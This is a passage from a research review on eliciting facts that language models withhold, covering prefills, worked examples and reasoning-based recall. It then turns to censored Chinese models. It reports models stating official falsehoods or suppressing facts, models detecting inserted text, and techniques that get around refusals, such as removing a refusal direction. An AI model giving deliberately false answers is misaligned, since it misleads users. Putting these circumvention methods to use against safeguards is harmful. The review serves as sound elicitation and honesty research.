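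Later measurements mostly agree. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same test to reasoning and mathematics problems and found that after fine-tuning on examples, 78.9% of tokens were still the base model's top choice. Reinforcement learning changed far fewer tokens. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that reinforcement learning altered Olmo's predictions most at the first two tokens and raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65. When the base model continued openings written by the trained model, it was about as accurate as the trained model.

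Position may matter partly because a model has the most options at the start of a reply. *Nudging* (2024) reports that base and tuned models disagree mainly where the base model is uncertain. The base model's top token had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the positions where tuning made a difference. If this explanation is right, a prefill should also help at later points where the model is uncertain how to continue, such as just after "I'm not certain, but".

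Training doesn't always concentrate its changes in the first few words of a reply. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a way of training models to reason about safety and reports large differences from the base model throughout the reply. Setting the first words might do much less in a model trained like that. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety protection is fragile when it depends on a reply's first few words.

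### Examples that show how to begin

Examples in the prompt make a model more likely to open its reply in a certain way but do not force it to. Lin and colleagues gave untuned base models a system prompt and the same three example exchanges for every request. The example replies began by affirming the request and giving some background, then set out the details. On the researchers' own test of 1,000 instructions, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, prompted this way, matched or outperformed their tuned versions.

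The same examples were used for all 1,000 requests, so they can't have supplied the answers. They showed the model what sort of text it was writing, and the model filled in the content from its weights. In terms of the chain rule, examples raise $P(c \mid x)$ for openings like their own, though they may also change how the reply continues. The test scored qualities such as helpfulness and clarity as well as factual accuracy, and it used base models, which hadn't been trained to abstain, so it doesn't show how well examples overcome abstention in a tuned model.

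The choice of examples should strongly affect whether a model answers or abstains. After three questions with confident answers, the natural continuation is another confident answer, whether or not the model knows the correct one. If one of the three is answered "I don't know", the model has a precedent for abstaining. A fair comparison of prompts therefore has to keep the mix of confident answers and abstentions constant.

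### Prefilling multiple-choice answers

The largest test of prefills on ordinary questions used them to get models to choose a letter. Researchers often score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply. This method is unreliable if the model would have written "I believe the answer is C", or if "A" would have been the first word of "A possible answer could be C".

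*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) compares two changes: beginning each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", and adding a request to the prompt to answer only with one of the options. The table gives the average change in accuracy over 14 benchmarks, in percentage points. The figures for the request are calculated from the published scores.

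| Model | Request in the prompt | Prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +23.1 | +25.9 |
| Gemma 7B | +8.0 | +14.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | +3.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.8 | +6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | −4.0 | +3.4 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | −4.1 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | −1.2 | +2.4 |
| Ministral 8B | −4.0 | +1.8 |

All eight models scored higher with the prefill than with the request, which lowered the scores of four. Gemma 2 9B gained by far the most from the prefill, but it gained nearly as much from the request. The prefill also lowered some scores on individual tests. For example, Gemma 7B's score on a test of moral stories fell from 77.5% to 64.3%. The researchers chose the prefill's wording because it had done well in preliminary trials, so a prefill chosen without such trials might help less.

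These gains reflect a change in how the models begin their replies rather than recovered knowledge. In a separate analysis, Cappelletti and colleagues let the models choose any token in the vocabulary and counted a reply as correct only if it began with the right letter. On a set of science questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.2% without the prefill and 96.9% with it. Yet the ordinary method, which compares only the probabilities of the answer letters, gave 97.1% without any prefill. The model already ranked the right letter above the other letters for nearly every question, but without the prefill it usually started its reply with some other word.

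On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, the prefill also made Llama much more likely to begin with a valid letter, but did not make those letters more likely to be correct. Without the prefill, Llama began with a valid letter 9.5% of the time and with the right one 6.4% of the time, so about 67% of its valid letters were correct. With the prefill, it began with a valid letter 99.3% of the time, and about 64% of these were correct.

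A reply that doesn't begin with a letter isn't necessarily an abstention, since it may state the right answer a few words later. The study didn't measure abstention, so it is good evidence that a prefill controls the form of a reply but only indirect evidence that a prefill can bring out a withheld fact.

### Openings that skip the working

A prefill can also make a model answer too soon. Wang, Dravid and colleagues asked Olmo how many students a school has if 834 of them, two thirds of the school, take music. When the reply began with "Answer", the model wrote "1002" and stopped after five tokens. When it began with "Okay", the model worked through the problem in 335 tokens and reached the correct answer, 1251.

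Starting with "Problem" scored even lower, at 6.3% across the 500 problems. In one reply, the model restated the task and listed the steps for solving it but never carried them out. Longer replies alone weren't enough to raise the score, since some openings produced replies about twice as long as "Okay" did and still scored below no prefill.

The timing of the words matters too. When the researchers inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph, accuracy was 69–71%, compared with 38% without it in that experiment. When they inserted it at the start of the third to sixth, accuracy fell to 23–30%, so a cue that helps early can lower accuracy once the reply has taken another direction.

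These cues don't transfer reliably between models, and none of the openings the researchers tried worked for Llama 3.1 8B. Written working also helps more obviously with mathematics than with a question about a band. But a prefill such as "The band was" calls for a name immediately, much as "Answer" calls for a number. If a model needs to write something first to recall the name, this prefill stops it from abstaining but also takes away its chance to recall the name.

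### Models that detect a prefill

A prefill makes the model continue words it didn't write, and some models can detect the inserted words. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between two options, such as indie games and blockbuster games. They kept the questions on which a model gave the same answer under seven wordings, then inserted text arguing for the other option. They put this text in the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or an earlier reply.

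The study measured detection by asking the model afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, and resistance by checking whether it went back to its usual choice. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged text it had actually written. With the most favourable way of asking, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. Only four of the eight models tested did better than chance.

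Whether a model detected inserted text was almost unrelated to whether it resisted it. When the text was inserted at the start of its answer, Opus 4.5 flagged it but still followed it in 28% of cases, and returned to its own preference without flagging it in 12%. Style affected detection most, and Anthropic's models detected inserted reasoning more often when a different model had rephrased it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's usual choice. In a further test with altered conversations, models asked only to continue almost never mentioned the change, so a normal-looking reply doesn't show that the model failed to detect it.

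The researchers excluded questions with factual answers, so these rates may not apply to such questions. The prefill "The band was" should be harder to detect than 25 words of advocacy because it is short, plain and doesn't argue for anything. But a model that usually abstains can still do so after this prefill. If it does, the test would undercount the facts the model can recall, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that its weights don't contain them.

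Taking the prefill from the model's own replies to similar questions is a sensible precaution, because imitating a model's style reduced explicit detection in the study. Experimenters should also report how often the model goes on to reject the prefill, and check the exact text sent to the model. In one of the study's pipelines, testing software had added hidden tags to earlier messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a sign that the text wasn't its own.

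### Recalling related facts before answering

A model that reasons before it replies writes its own opening, and this may help it recall a fact. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared three models with reasoning switched on and off. They used the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which covers spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 100 replies per question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ replies is correct.

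Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The gain doesn't seem to come from breaking questions into steps, because about 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one fact, and reasoning helped with these at least as clearly as with the complex ones.

To find out what does help, the researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with other text:

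| Condition | What the model had before answering | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | "Let me think." repeated to the length of its original reasoning | On |
| Single dummy | "Let me think." once | On |
| Facts | A list of facts taken from its original reasoning | On or off |
| Dummy facts | A meaningless sentence repeated to the length of that list | On or off |

The repeated phrase alone raised the accuracy of single replies from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with no reasoning. It also did better than writing the phrase once, so the benefit doesn't come only from being in reasoning mode. The researchers infer that the extra tokens let the model do more computation before it answers. On SimpleQA Verified, however, the benefit increased with the number of tokens up to about 2,000 and then declined.

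To test the other explanation, which they call factual priming, the researchers had a language model extract the facts from each piece of reasoning. They removed facts that restated the question or linked it to the correct answer or to the answer the model had given. The remaining facts produced clearly higher pass@k than dummy text of similar length, whether reasoning was on or off. On EntityQuestions with reasoning on, these facts did as well as the full reasoning.

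In one example, when asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, Gemini answered "Jitari Malla". When given a list of facts about the earlier kings that didn't state that Birendra was the tenth, it correctly named Birendra. When given dummy text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

The evidence for factual priming is good, but it is strongest when the model gets many attempts. On slightly reduced versions of the two sets, Gemini's single-reply accuracy was 27.9% and 56.9% with normal reasoning, compared with 26.2% and 55.4% with a repeated phrase. Meaningless text therefore seems to account for most of the gain a user would see in one reply.

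The advantage over many attempts could also come from greater variety in the prompts. The lists came from different pieces of reasoning, so the prompt varied from one sample to the next, whereas the dummy text changed only in length. More varied prompts tend to produce more varied answers, which raises the chance that at least one of 100 answers is right. Supplying true facts about a different subject would test this, because those lists would vary just as much without being related to the question.

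### When the recalled facts are false

The model writes these facts itself, so some of them are wrong. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues had the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check each one with a web search. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of replies were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

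Much of this gap probably reflects differences between the questions, since an obscure subject makes both a false intermediate fact and a wrong answer more likely, even if neither causes the other. The researchers therefore compared replies to the same question and plotted accuracy with false facts against accuracy with true ones. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, and the researchers interpret a slope below 1 as a sign that false facts lower accuracy. But each accuracy figure could be based on as few as ten replies, and random error in the accuracy with true facts, on the horizontal axis, flattens the fitted line even if false facts have no effect.

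Another of their results is more convincing. They calculated the accuracy they would get by keeping only certain replies to each question:

| Replies kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Reasoning contains facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Reasoning contains only true facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Since the questions are the same in every row, their difficulty can't explain the differences. Answers are about 3 points better when the stated facts are true, far less than the raw gaps suggest. This difference doesn't prove that a false fact causes a wrong answer, because a reply that goes wrong early may contain both. Inserting a false fact into otherwise identical reasoning would test that directly.

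### Facts that hint at the answer

A fact that a user adds to a question, such as "The Boardwalk was a music venue in Manchester", may be new to the model and can narrow the possible answers. Facts that the model recalls, such as Gemini's list of the kings of Nepal, can't add new information because they come from its own weights.

When a hint narrows the possible answers, a correct guess can look just like recall. Suppose a model can name 200 British bands, ten of them from Manchester, but has no information about who played at the Boardwalk. If it picks at random, it names Oasis, the correct answer, 0.5% of the time. A hint that limits it to Manchester bands raises this to 10%, even though the model has no memory of the concert. The real figure could be far higher, because Oasis is much more famous than most bands from the city.

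Removing the answer from the hint isn't enough to prevent this. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues also used a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the correct answer, and the remaining facts still helped more than dummy text, though by a smaller margin. This tests their explanation because the model had produced the facts itself. If a user had supplied them, they could have helped by narrowing the possible answers.

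As with suffixes, invented subjects provide a control. Suppose the model names Oasis 45% of the time when asked about the Boardwalk. If it also names Oasis for 40% of invented Manchester venues, the hint explains nearly all of its success. If it names Oasis for only 5% of them, the model probably does link the band to the club.

Asking the model to list what it knows about the club before answering avoids the problem, because the request adds no information. The results with extracted facts suggest that such a list could help even with reasoning switched off, but the researchers took those facts from reasoning the model had already done. A model told to list facts may also make some up and then base its answer on them.

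## A test on politically censored facts

To study withheld facts, researchers need questions that a model can answer correctly but usually doesn't. One way to get them is to train a model to keep a secret, as *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) did with three families of models before testing ways to elicit the secrets. The experimenter knows exactly what such a model is withholding, but an artificial secret may be easier to elicit than facts that a company has trained its model to withhold.

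*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses existing models instead. Some Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent certain political topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, yet the models sometimes state the facts anyway. For example, the researchers asked Qwen3-32B what happened to the relatives of Liu Xiaobo, a dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 while in prison. One reply was that the government had placed no special restrictions on them, while another reply to the same prompt described surveillance and pressure. The model can therefore recall at least some of the facts withheld in the first reply.

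Among the Chinese models, the researchers found censorship in the Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax families, while GLM, MiMo and Kimi models scored high on honesty without special prompting.

### What DeepSeek-R1 leaves out of its replies

With a reasoning model, researchers can also compare the reasoning with the reply. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) did this for DeepSeek-R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material that the Chinese authorities have censored, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each one.

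Prompts on 12 topics (1.9%) led to an error message or an empty reply. For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning contained at least one keyword from the topic but the reply contained none. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

These results don't establish that the model recalled the facts about 72 topics and then left them out. Reasoning often starts by restating the question, so it can contain a keyword without any of the facts. A reply can also discuss an event without naming it. The comparison group had only 20 unrelated topics, which would produce no cases about one time in ten even if their rate were also 11.1%. However, a finer measure, the proportion of keywords from the reasoning that reappeared in the reply, was also significantly lower for the sensitive topics.

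Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is based on, to estimate what R1's replies should have contained. They then compared V3's output with R1's replies. Words such as "government", "transparency" and "data" often appeared only in V3's output, and the researchers infer that R1 suppresses language about accountability. But V3 received only the reasoning and may have responded by reviewing it, which would explain why "comment", "suggestion" and "improve" were also often missing from R1's replies.

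The audit is fair evidence that some replies drift from the topic of the reasoning. To show that the replies left out facts, the researchers would have needed a list of facts to look for in both the reasoning and the reply.

### Ninety questions and their reference facts

The Qwen researchers made such a list. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions for them, 80 on each of 12 topics, including Tibet, Falun Gong and the Great Leap Forward. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies 0 for false claims, 50 for a refusal and 100 for a correct answer. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores. They used 10 to choose the wording of their prompts and the other 90 for the test.

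Because a refusal scored 50, this procedure favoured questions that the model answers falsely over those it refuses. The researchers wanted this, since they were studying honesty rather than ways around refusals. But the test covers only the questions on which ordinary prompting did worst, so it can't show whether a prompt that helps on these makes answers to the other 860 worse.

The reference facts come from GPT-4.1 mini, which answered each question 20 times. GPT-5.2 extracted the politically sensitive claims, software merged near-duplicates, and Gemini 3 Flash checked whether the claims were correct. This left over 1,500 facts, or roughly 17 per question. Some are hard to guess, such as that Charter 08, a manifesto Liu helped to write, was inspired by Czechoslovakia's Charter 77. Others are closer to interpretation, such as the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation deepened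 public suspicion after an incident in the Hong Kong metro. The fact count excludes true statements that GPT-4.1 mini never made.

Gemini 3 Flash also judged the replies. It first decided whether a reply was a refusal, meaning a reply that gave no information. It then rated honesty from 0 to 100, counting both accuracy and completeness, and checked whether the reply stated, contradicted or did not mention each reference fact. For the honesty score, Gemini received only the question and the reply, so the score depends on its own knowledge of the subject.

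A reply can state many reference facts and still get a low honesty score. Liu Xiaobo's wife is Liu Xia, but one of Qwen3-32B's replies called her Zhang Lili, and others called her Wang Jie, Zhao Weigui or Zhu Yu. The reply that called her Zhang Lili stated 11 reference facts and contradicted only one, yet its honesty score was 15. Getting the model to discuss a censored subject can therefore produce real facts and invented details in the same reply, and a count of reference facts misses most of the inventions.

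### Seven ways of asking

The researchers tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and collected ten replies to each question. They compared an ordinary question with five kinds of prompt:

- **Honesty instruction:** a system prompt tells the model to be truthful and complete.
- **Prefilled reply:** the reply begins with the question rephrased as an unfinished statement.
- **Prefilled user turn:** after the model's first reply, the model continues a follow-up message in the user's voice.
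- **Continuation:** the researchers remove the chat format and give the model a document to continue. In the document, a censored assistant has avoided the question and an unbiased one is about to answer.
- **Worked examples:** 16 earlier exchanges contain truthful answers to unrelated questions.

They also fine-tuned both models to be more honest. The table gives the percentage of reference facts that each model stated or contradicted over ten replies. The remaining facts never came up.

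| Method | 32B: stated | 32B: contradicted | 8B: stated | 8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Honesty instruction | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| Prefilled reply | 77.4% | 14.7% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Prefilled user turn | 53.6% | 21.0% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Continuation | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| Worked examples | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
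| Fine-tuning | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |

Most of these figures have a standard error of 2–4 percentage points, so the top two prompts are effectively tied on the 32B model. On the 8B model, continuation is clearly the best prompt.

Asking again also helps. A single ordinary reply from the 32B model stated 44.9% of the facts on average, while ten replies together stated 68.8%. A single reply after the worked examples stated 72.3%, so the examples help someone who asks only once much more than someone willing to ask ten times.

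Turning on reasoning made little difference. With an ordinary question, the share of facts stated rose from 68.8% to 74.2% in the 32B model and fell from 26.5% to 22.3% in the 8B model, and neither change is much larger than the margin of error. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall facts, so this small effect suggests that difficulty with recall isn't the main reason the models omit these facts.

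### Fewer refusals without fewer falsehoods

The 8B model's results for single replies show why experimenters need to count refusals and false answers separately. The table adds an intervention in which the researchers removed a refusal-associated direction from the model's activations. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Method, 8B model | Refusals | Replies with falsehoods | Falsehoods among non-refusals |
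|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 17.6% | 45.4% | 55% |
| Honesty instruction | 35.4% | 36.2% | 56% |
| Prefilled reply | 9.0% | 48.3% | 53% |
| Worked examples | 13.1% | 48.4% | 56% |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.6% | 57.8% | 58% |
| Continuation | 5.1% | 29.4% | 31% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.9% | 37.0% | 37% |

The honesty instruction appears to have reduced falsehoods, but only by making the model refuse twice as often. When the model did answer, its replies contained falsehoods as often as before. Removing the refusal direction almost eliminated refusals, but the additional answers seem to have been false about as often as the rest.

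In this model, refusing and repeating the official account look like separate behaviors, since removing one leaves the other in place. In the 32B model, however, removing the refusal direction lowered the share of replies with falsehoods from 36.6% to 23.4%.

Some studies discard refusals before calculating their results, including *Telling FIBS* (2026), which also uses politically censored questions and has a judge label each reply as truthful, deceptive or a refusal. Discarding refusals is reasonable when studying how to detect deception, but in a comparison of prompts it would hide that the honesty instruction doubled the refusal rate.

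### Why the prefills did so little

For the question about Liu's family, the prefill was an unfinished sentence about how his relatives "were treated" after the Nobel Prize. The official account fitted this wording as well as the true one did, and Qwen3-32B completed the sentence with the official account, that the authorities had treated them in accordance with the law.

Prefilling the user's turn was meant to get around this. If training mainly affects what the model writes as the assistant, the model might state the facts when writing as the user. Earlier audits of models with hidden behaviour had reported success with this method.

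Here it lowered the share of facts that each model stated. The 8B model usually stopped after a few words, in one case adding only that restrictions were "happening". The 32B model tended to finish the user's message and then write a reply, which was usually still censored.

The 8B model contradicted only 20.7% of the facts this way, its lowest figure apart from fine-tuning. But its text was so short that 60.9% of the facts never came up, so the low figure isn't a sign of honesty.

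### Continuing a document

The continuation prompt removes the markers that identify the text as an assistant's reply, and it also describes the previous answer as censored. The published comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. The researchers chose this prompt for both models after trying three documents on the ten development questions.

The description also hints that the true answer differs from the official one. Many of the reference facts describe repression, so a model with no information about an event could use this hint to match some of them by writing that the authorities detained or harassed people. Asking about invented crackdowns would show how often this happens.

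Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the lists also contain names, dates and other details that are hard to guess. The continuations show that some models have learned what developers censor. DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 often answered the question, then wrote more examples of censored questions, many similar to those in the test.

### Examples with nothing to do with politics

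The worked examples came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The researchers had each model answer the questions, removed the incorrect answers, and drew 16 of the remaining question-answer pairs at random for each reply. The examples can't have supplied the censored facts, because each model had written its own answers and they weren't about the censored topics.

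Their truthfulness wasn't essential either. When the researchers replaced them with exchanges from ordinary chats, the honesty score still rose well above the baseline. The researchers suggest that censorship training may have less effect in a conversation with several exchanges than in response to a single question.

If so, sixteen polite refusals should help too, but they might instead make the model more likely to refuse. Comparing them with sixteen answers of the same length would show whether the model responds to the length of the conversation or to the pattern of answering in it. The honesty score fell when the researchers used 32 examples, so adding more didn't always help.

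Another possible explanation is that the examples make a sensitive question look like ordinary curiosity. When the prompt included them, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning often described the user as seeming curious and having asked a wide range of factual questions, before turning to what the reply should include. This remains a hypothesis, because a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of why it gives an answer.

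The examples may also lead to longer replies, which have room for more facts. In the 32B model, a single reply contained 72.3% of the facts after the examples and 53.5% with continuation, but the honesty scores were similar, at 66.1 and 62.9. In the published samples, replies that follow the examples are often long lists with headings, while the continuations are a paragraph long. Much of the gap in facts may therefore come from length. The comparison would be fairer if all replies had the same word limit, or if it measured the share of their claims that are true.

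### Larger models

The researchers then tried the two best prompts on three much larger models. The table shows the percentage of reference facts stated over ten replies, with the percentage contradicted in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary question | Continuation | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% (24.8%) | 86.7% (2.0%) | 92.0% (3.6%) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% (30.8%) | 91.7% (2.2%) | 87.4% (6.5%) |
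| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% (32.2%) | 80.5% (7.2%) | 67.2% (20.1%) |

These gains are larger than those for Qwen3-32B, whose errors determined which questions were included, which is good evidence that the two prompts aren't just correcting that model's quirks. With an ordinary question, DeepSeek-R1 stated about as many facts as the small 8B model, but with the examples it stated 92%, so a low score on ordinary questions gives little indication of how much a model can recall.

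The continuation prompt and the prompt with examples performed similarly on DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5. On Qwen3.5-397B, continuation did much better, and the model contradicted almost three times as many facts when given the examples. The researchers nevertheless describe the two prompts as performing very similarly on these models.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that no method eliminated false replies. With continuation, the best method on this measure, 5.6% of DeepSeek-R1's replies still contained a falsehood. The rate was 3.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, the researchers' uncensored reference, so some of the remaining errors may not be due to censorship. But a user who sees one fluent reply still can't tell whether it is false.

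### Changing the weights instead of the prompt

Fine-tuning had by far the largest effect on the 8B model. The researchers trained it on conversations in which an assistant, sometimes under instructions to mislead, had replied to a user. The user then asked whether the reply was fully honest, and the model learned to answer candidly. None of the conversations concerned the censored topics. Over ten replies, the share of facts the model stated rose from 26% to 73%.

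Because the training data didn't contain the facts, the model must have already encoded most of them or been able to infer them. Continuation, the best prompt for this model, reached 61%, which is about three quarters of the gain from training, without changing the weights. Since training still brought out more facts than the best prompt, a model may know a fact even when several good prompts fail to elicit it.

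Training for honesty did not always work better than prompting. In the 32B model, the same kind of training raised the share of facts from 69% to only 77%, no more than a prefilled reply did and less than the worked examples did.

It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the honesty training. Training on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and replies, raised honesty scores too. When the researchers kept Alpaca's instructions but replaced the replies with ones written by DeepSeek-V3.2, the gain disappeared. They suggest the original replies may have taught the models different values, or further training of almost any kind may undo some of the censorship. The DeepSeek result counts against the second explanation, at least in its simplest form.

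### Asking the model to check its own reply

The researchers also tested whether the models could recognise their own false replies. In one version, they showed a model its own reply as though another model had written it and asked whether the reply was accurate. In another, they continued the conversation and asked the model whether it had just made any inaccurate or biased statements.

They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of false replies a model flags and the share of truthful replies it accepts. Random guessing would score 50%.

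| Who judged the reply | Qwen3-32B's replies | 8B model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, told that another wrote it | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same model, asked to confess | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |

The 8B model flagged 95.5% of its false replies when the prompt attributed them to another model, but only 20.5% when the prompt asked it directly to confess. When asked to confess, it also flagged errors in 51.6% of its truthful replies, a higher rate than for its false ones.

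Judging a reply tests recognition rather than recall. The researchers also left out ambiguous replies, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Even so, the results suggest a simple way to check an answer that may be censored, which is to paste it into a new conversation and ask for an assessment of it as someone else's work.

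## Testing whether a phrasing effect holds across questions and models

The tests of Qwen on censored facts used ten separate questions to choose prompts and counted refusals separately from false answers. Testing an ordinary suffix requires the same precautions and several more. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether adding "If you are not certain, give your best guess" leads models to state facts they otherwise withhold. Each part of the test below rules out a different explanation for the result.

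| Part of the test | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Questions screened for facts the model can recall | The suffix failed only because there was nothing to recover |
| Questions about invented subjects | The suffix makes the model answer anything |
| Several paraphrases of the suffix | The effect depends on one particular sentence |
| Neutral sentences of the same length | Any added text would have had the same effect |
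| Base and tuned versions of each model | The effect has nothing to do with instruction tuning |
| Repeated replies to every prompt | The difference comes from random sampling |
| Held-out questions for the final test | The experimenter picked the suffix that happened to suit the first set |

The screen should use prompts that don't contain the answer, and it should meet the standards for recall described earlier. It can also make the suffix look more effective than it is. Suppose the experimenter asks each question once, keeps the ones that got "I don't know" and then adds the suffix. The model will answer some of these correctly in, say, 30% of its replies even without the suffix. The experimenter therefore has to collect new replies without the suffix as a baseline, rather than reuse the replies used to select the questions.

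Invented subjects serve as a control here, as they did in the earlier checks for heuristics and hints. A rise in the attempt rate from 50% to 90% on known facts means little if the rate also rises from 10% to 80% on questions about invented people.

### Unrelated text can change answers too

A neutral sentence is a useful precaution because text with no bearing on a question can have a large effect. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for system prompts that raised a model's score without mentioning the task. A language model wrote 24 candidates on topics such as tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejected any that contained banned words, such as "calculate" for mathematics. The researchers kept the five best candidates, had the language model vary them, and repeated this over three rounds. They used separate questions for the search, the final choice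 and the test.

With Qwen3.5-27B, the unrelated prompts averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for the best general-purpose prompt and 68.0% for prompts that a program optimised for each task. On the two smallest models, the best general-purpose prompts did slightly better than the unrelated ones. The meaning of the unrelated prompts seems to have mattered little, since on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, those made mostly of meaningless characters scored 55.2% with the 27B model and the readable ones scored 54.4%.

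The main comparison doesn't include the bare question, so it can't show whether the unrelated prompts helped or the general-purpose ones hurt. Some scores are also suspiciously low. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the 27B model scored only 47–83% with general-purpose prompts, although a 7B model reached 89% with an optimised one. Replies that hit the length limit or that the program scored incorrectly could produce such a gap. Even the meaningless prompts kept a few English words about the answer format, and those words may account for much of the prompts' effect.

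The unrelated prompts also transferred badly. Prompts found for Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K scored 90% there, but prompts found for the same model on medical questions scored 14% on GSM8K.

Because these prompts were selected through a long search, a neutral sentence chosen at random should usually have a smaller effect. But one neutral sentence is too few for a comparison. If a suffix adds 8 points and five neutral sentences change accuracy by between −3 and +7 points, there is little reason to attribute the gain to the suffix's meaning. If the suffix includes a request about format, the neutral sentences should include the same request, since "answer in one word" can change the results on its own.

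Irrelevant text can have opposite effects on different models. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. They inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the statement and the question. This raised the share of answers that repeated the falsehood from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B, but lowered it by 28 percentage points in Qwen3 4B and by 39 in the base version of Ministral 3 3B. The result of a neutral control on one model therefore can't be used for another.

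### Consistency and spread

Attempt rate and accuracy among attempts, defined at the start, are the first two measures to report. A third is consistency, the share of pairs of wordings that lead to the same answer. If $a_i$ is the answer to wording $i$ of a question and there are $n$ wordings, then

$$C = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a_j]$$

A model that answers "Oasis" to four wordings of a question and "Blur" to the fifth gives the same answer on six of the ten pairs of wordings, so its consistency is $C = 0.6$. ParaRel, a 2021 collection of paraphrased prompts about facts, made this kind of measure familiar. Consistency means little without accuracy, because a model that abstains five times, or names the same wrong band five times, also gets a perfect score.

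Some rewordings should change the answer. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance scenarios with nine versions of each question. One version asked whether the policyholder was covered, another asked whether he was not covered, and others swapped the order of the options. A model that favours "yes" looks consistent if every version has the same correct answer, but it contradicts itself if half the versions reverse the question. The same method works for yes-or-no questions about facts.

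The fourth measure is spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst wordings. It comes from FormatSpread, a method that finds how much layout changes can affect a score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a spread of 76 points from that work. PromptEval, another 2024 method, estimates the distribution of accuracy over many prompts, which shows typical accuracy as well as the extremes.

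Spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst wordings, is never negative and tends to grow with the number of wordings. Suppose ten wordings are equivalent and the model has a 60% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly under any of them. Sampling alone would produce a spread of about 11 points on average. To allow for this, an experimenter can run a single wording ten times and compare the spread across those runs with the spread across the ten wordings.

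*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) applies five templates to 50 open models on multiple-choice tests. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a score for how much replies to one question vary across equivalent prompts, and a benchmark that reports the worst prompt for each question. The worst case matters more than the average to someone relying on a single answer, but according to the paper, the worst prompt is often hard to predict, even for strong models.

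### A paired test on 200 questions

Suppose a model answers the same 200 questions once with the suffix and once with a neutral sentence. Only the reply with the suffix is correct on 40 questions, and only the reply with the neutral sentence is correct on 15. On the other 145, the two replies are either both correct or both wrong. The suffix has a net gain of 25 correct answers, or 12.5 percentage points.

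McNemar's test uses only the 55 questions that changed. If the suffix made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. With $b$ gains and $c$ losses, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-15)^2}{55} \approx 11.4$$

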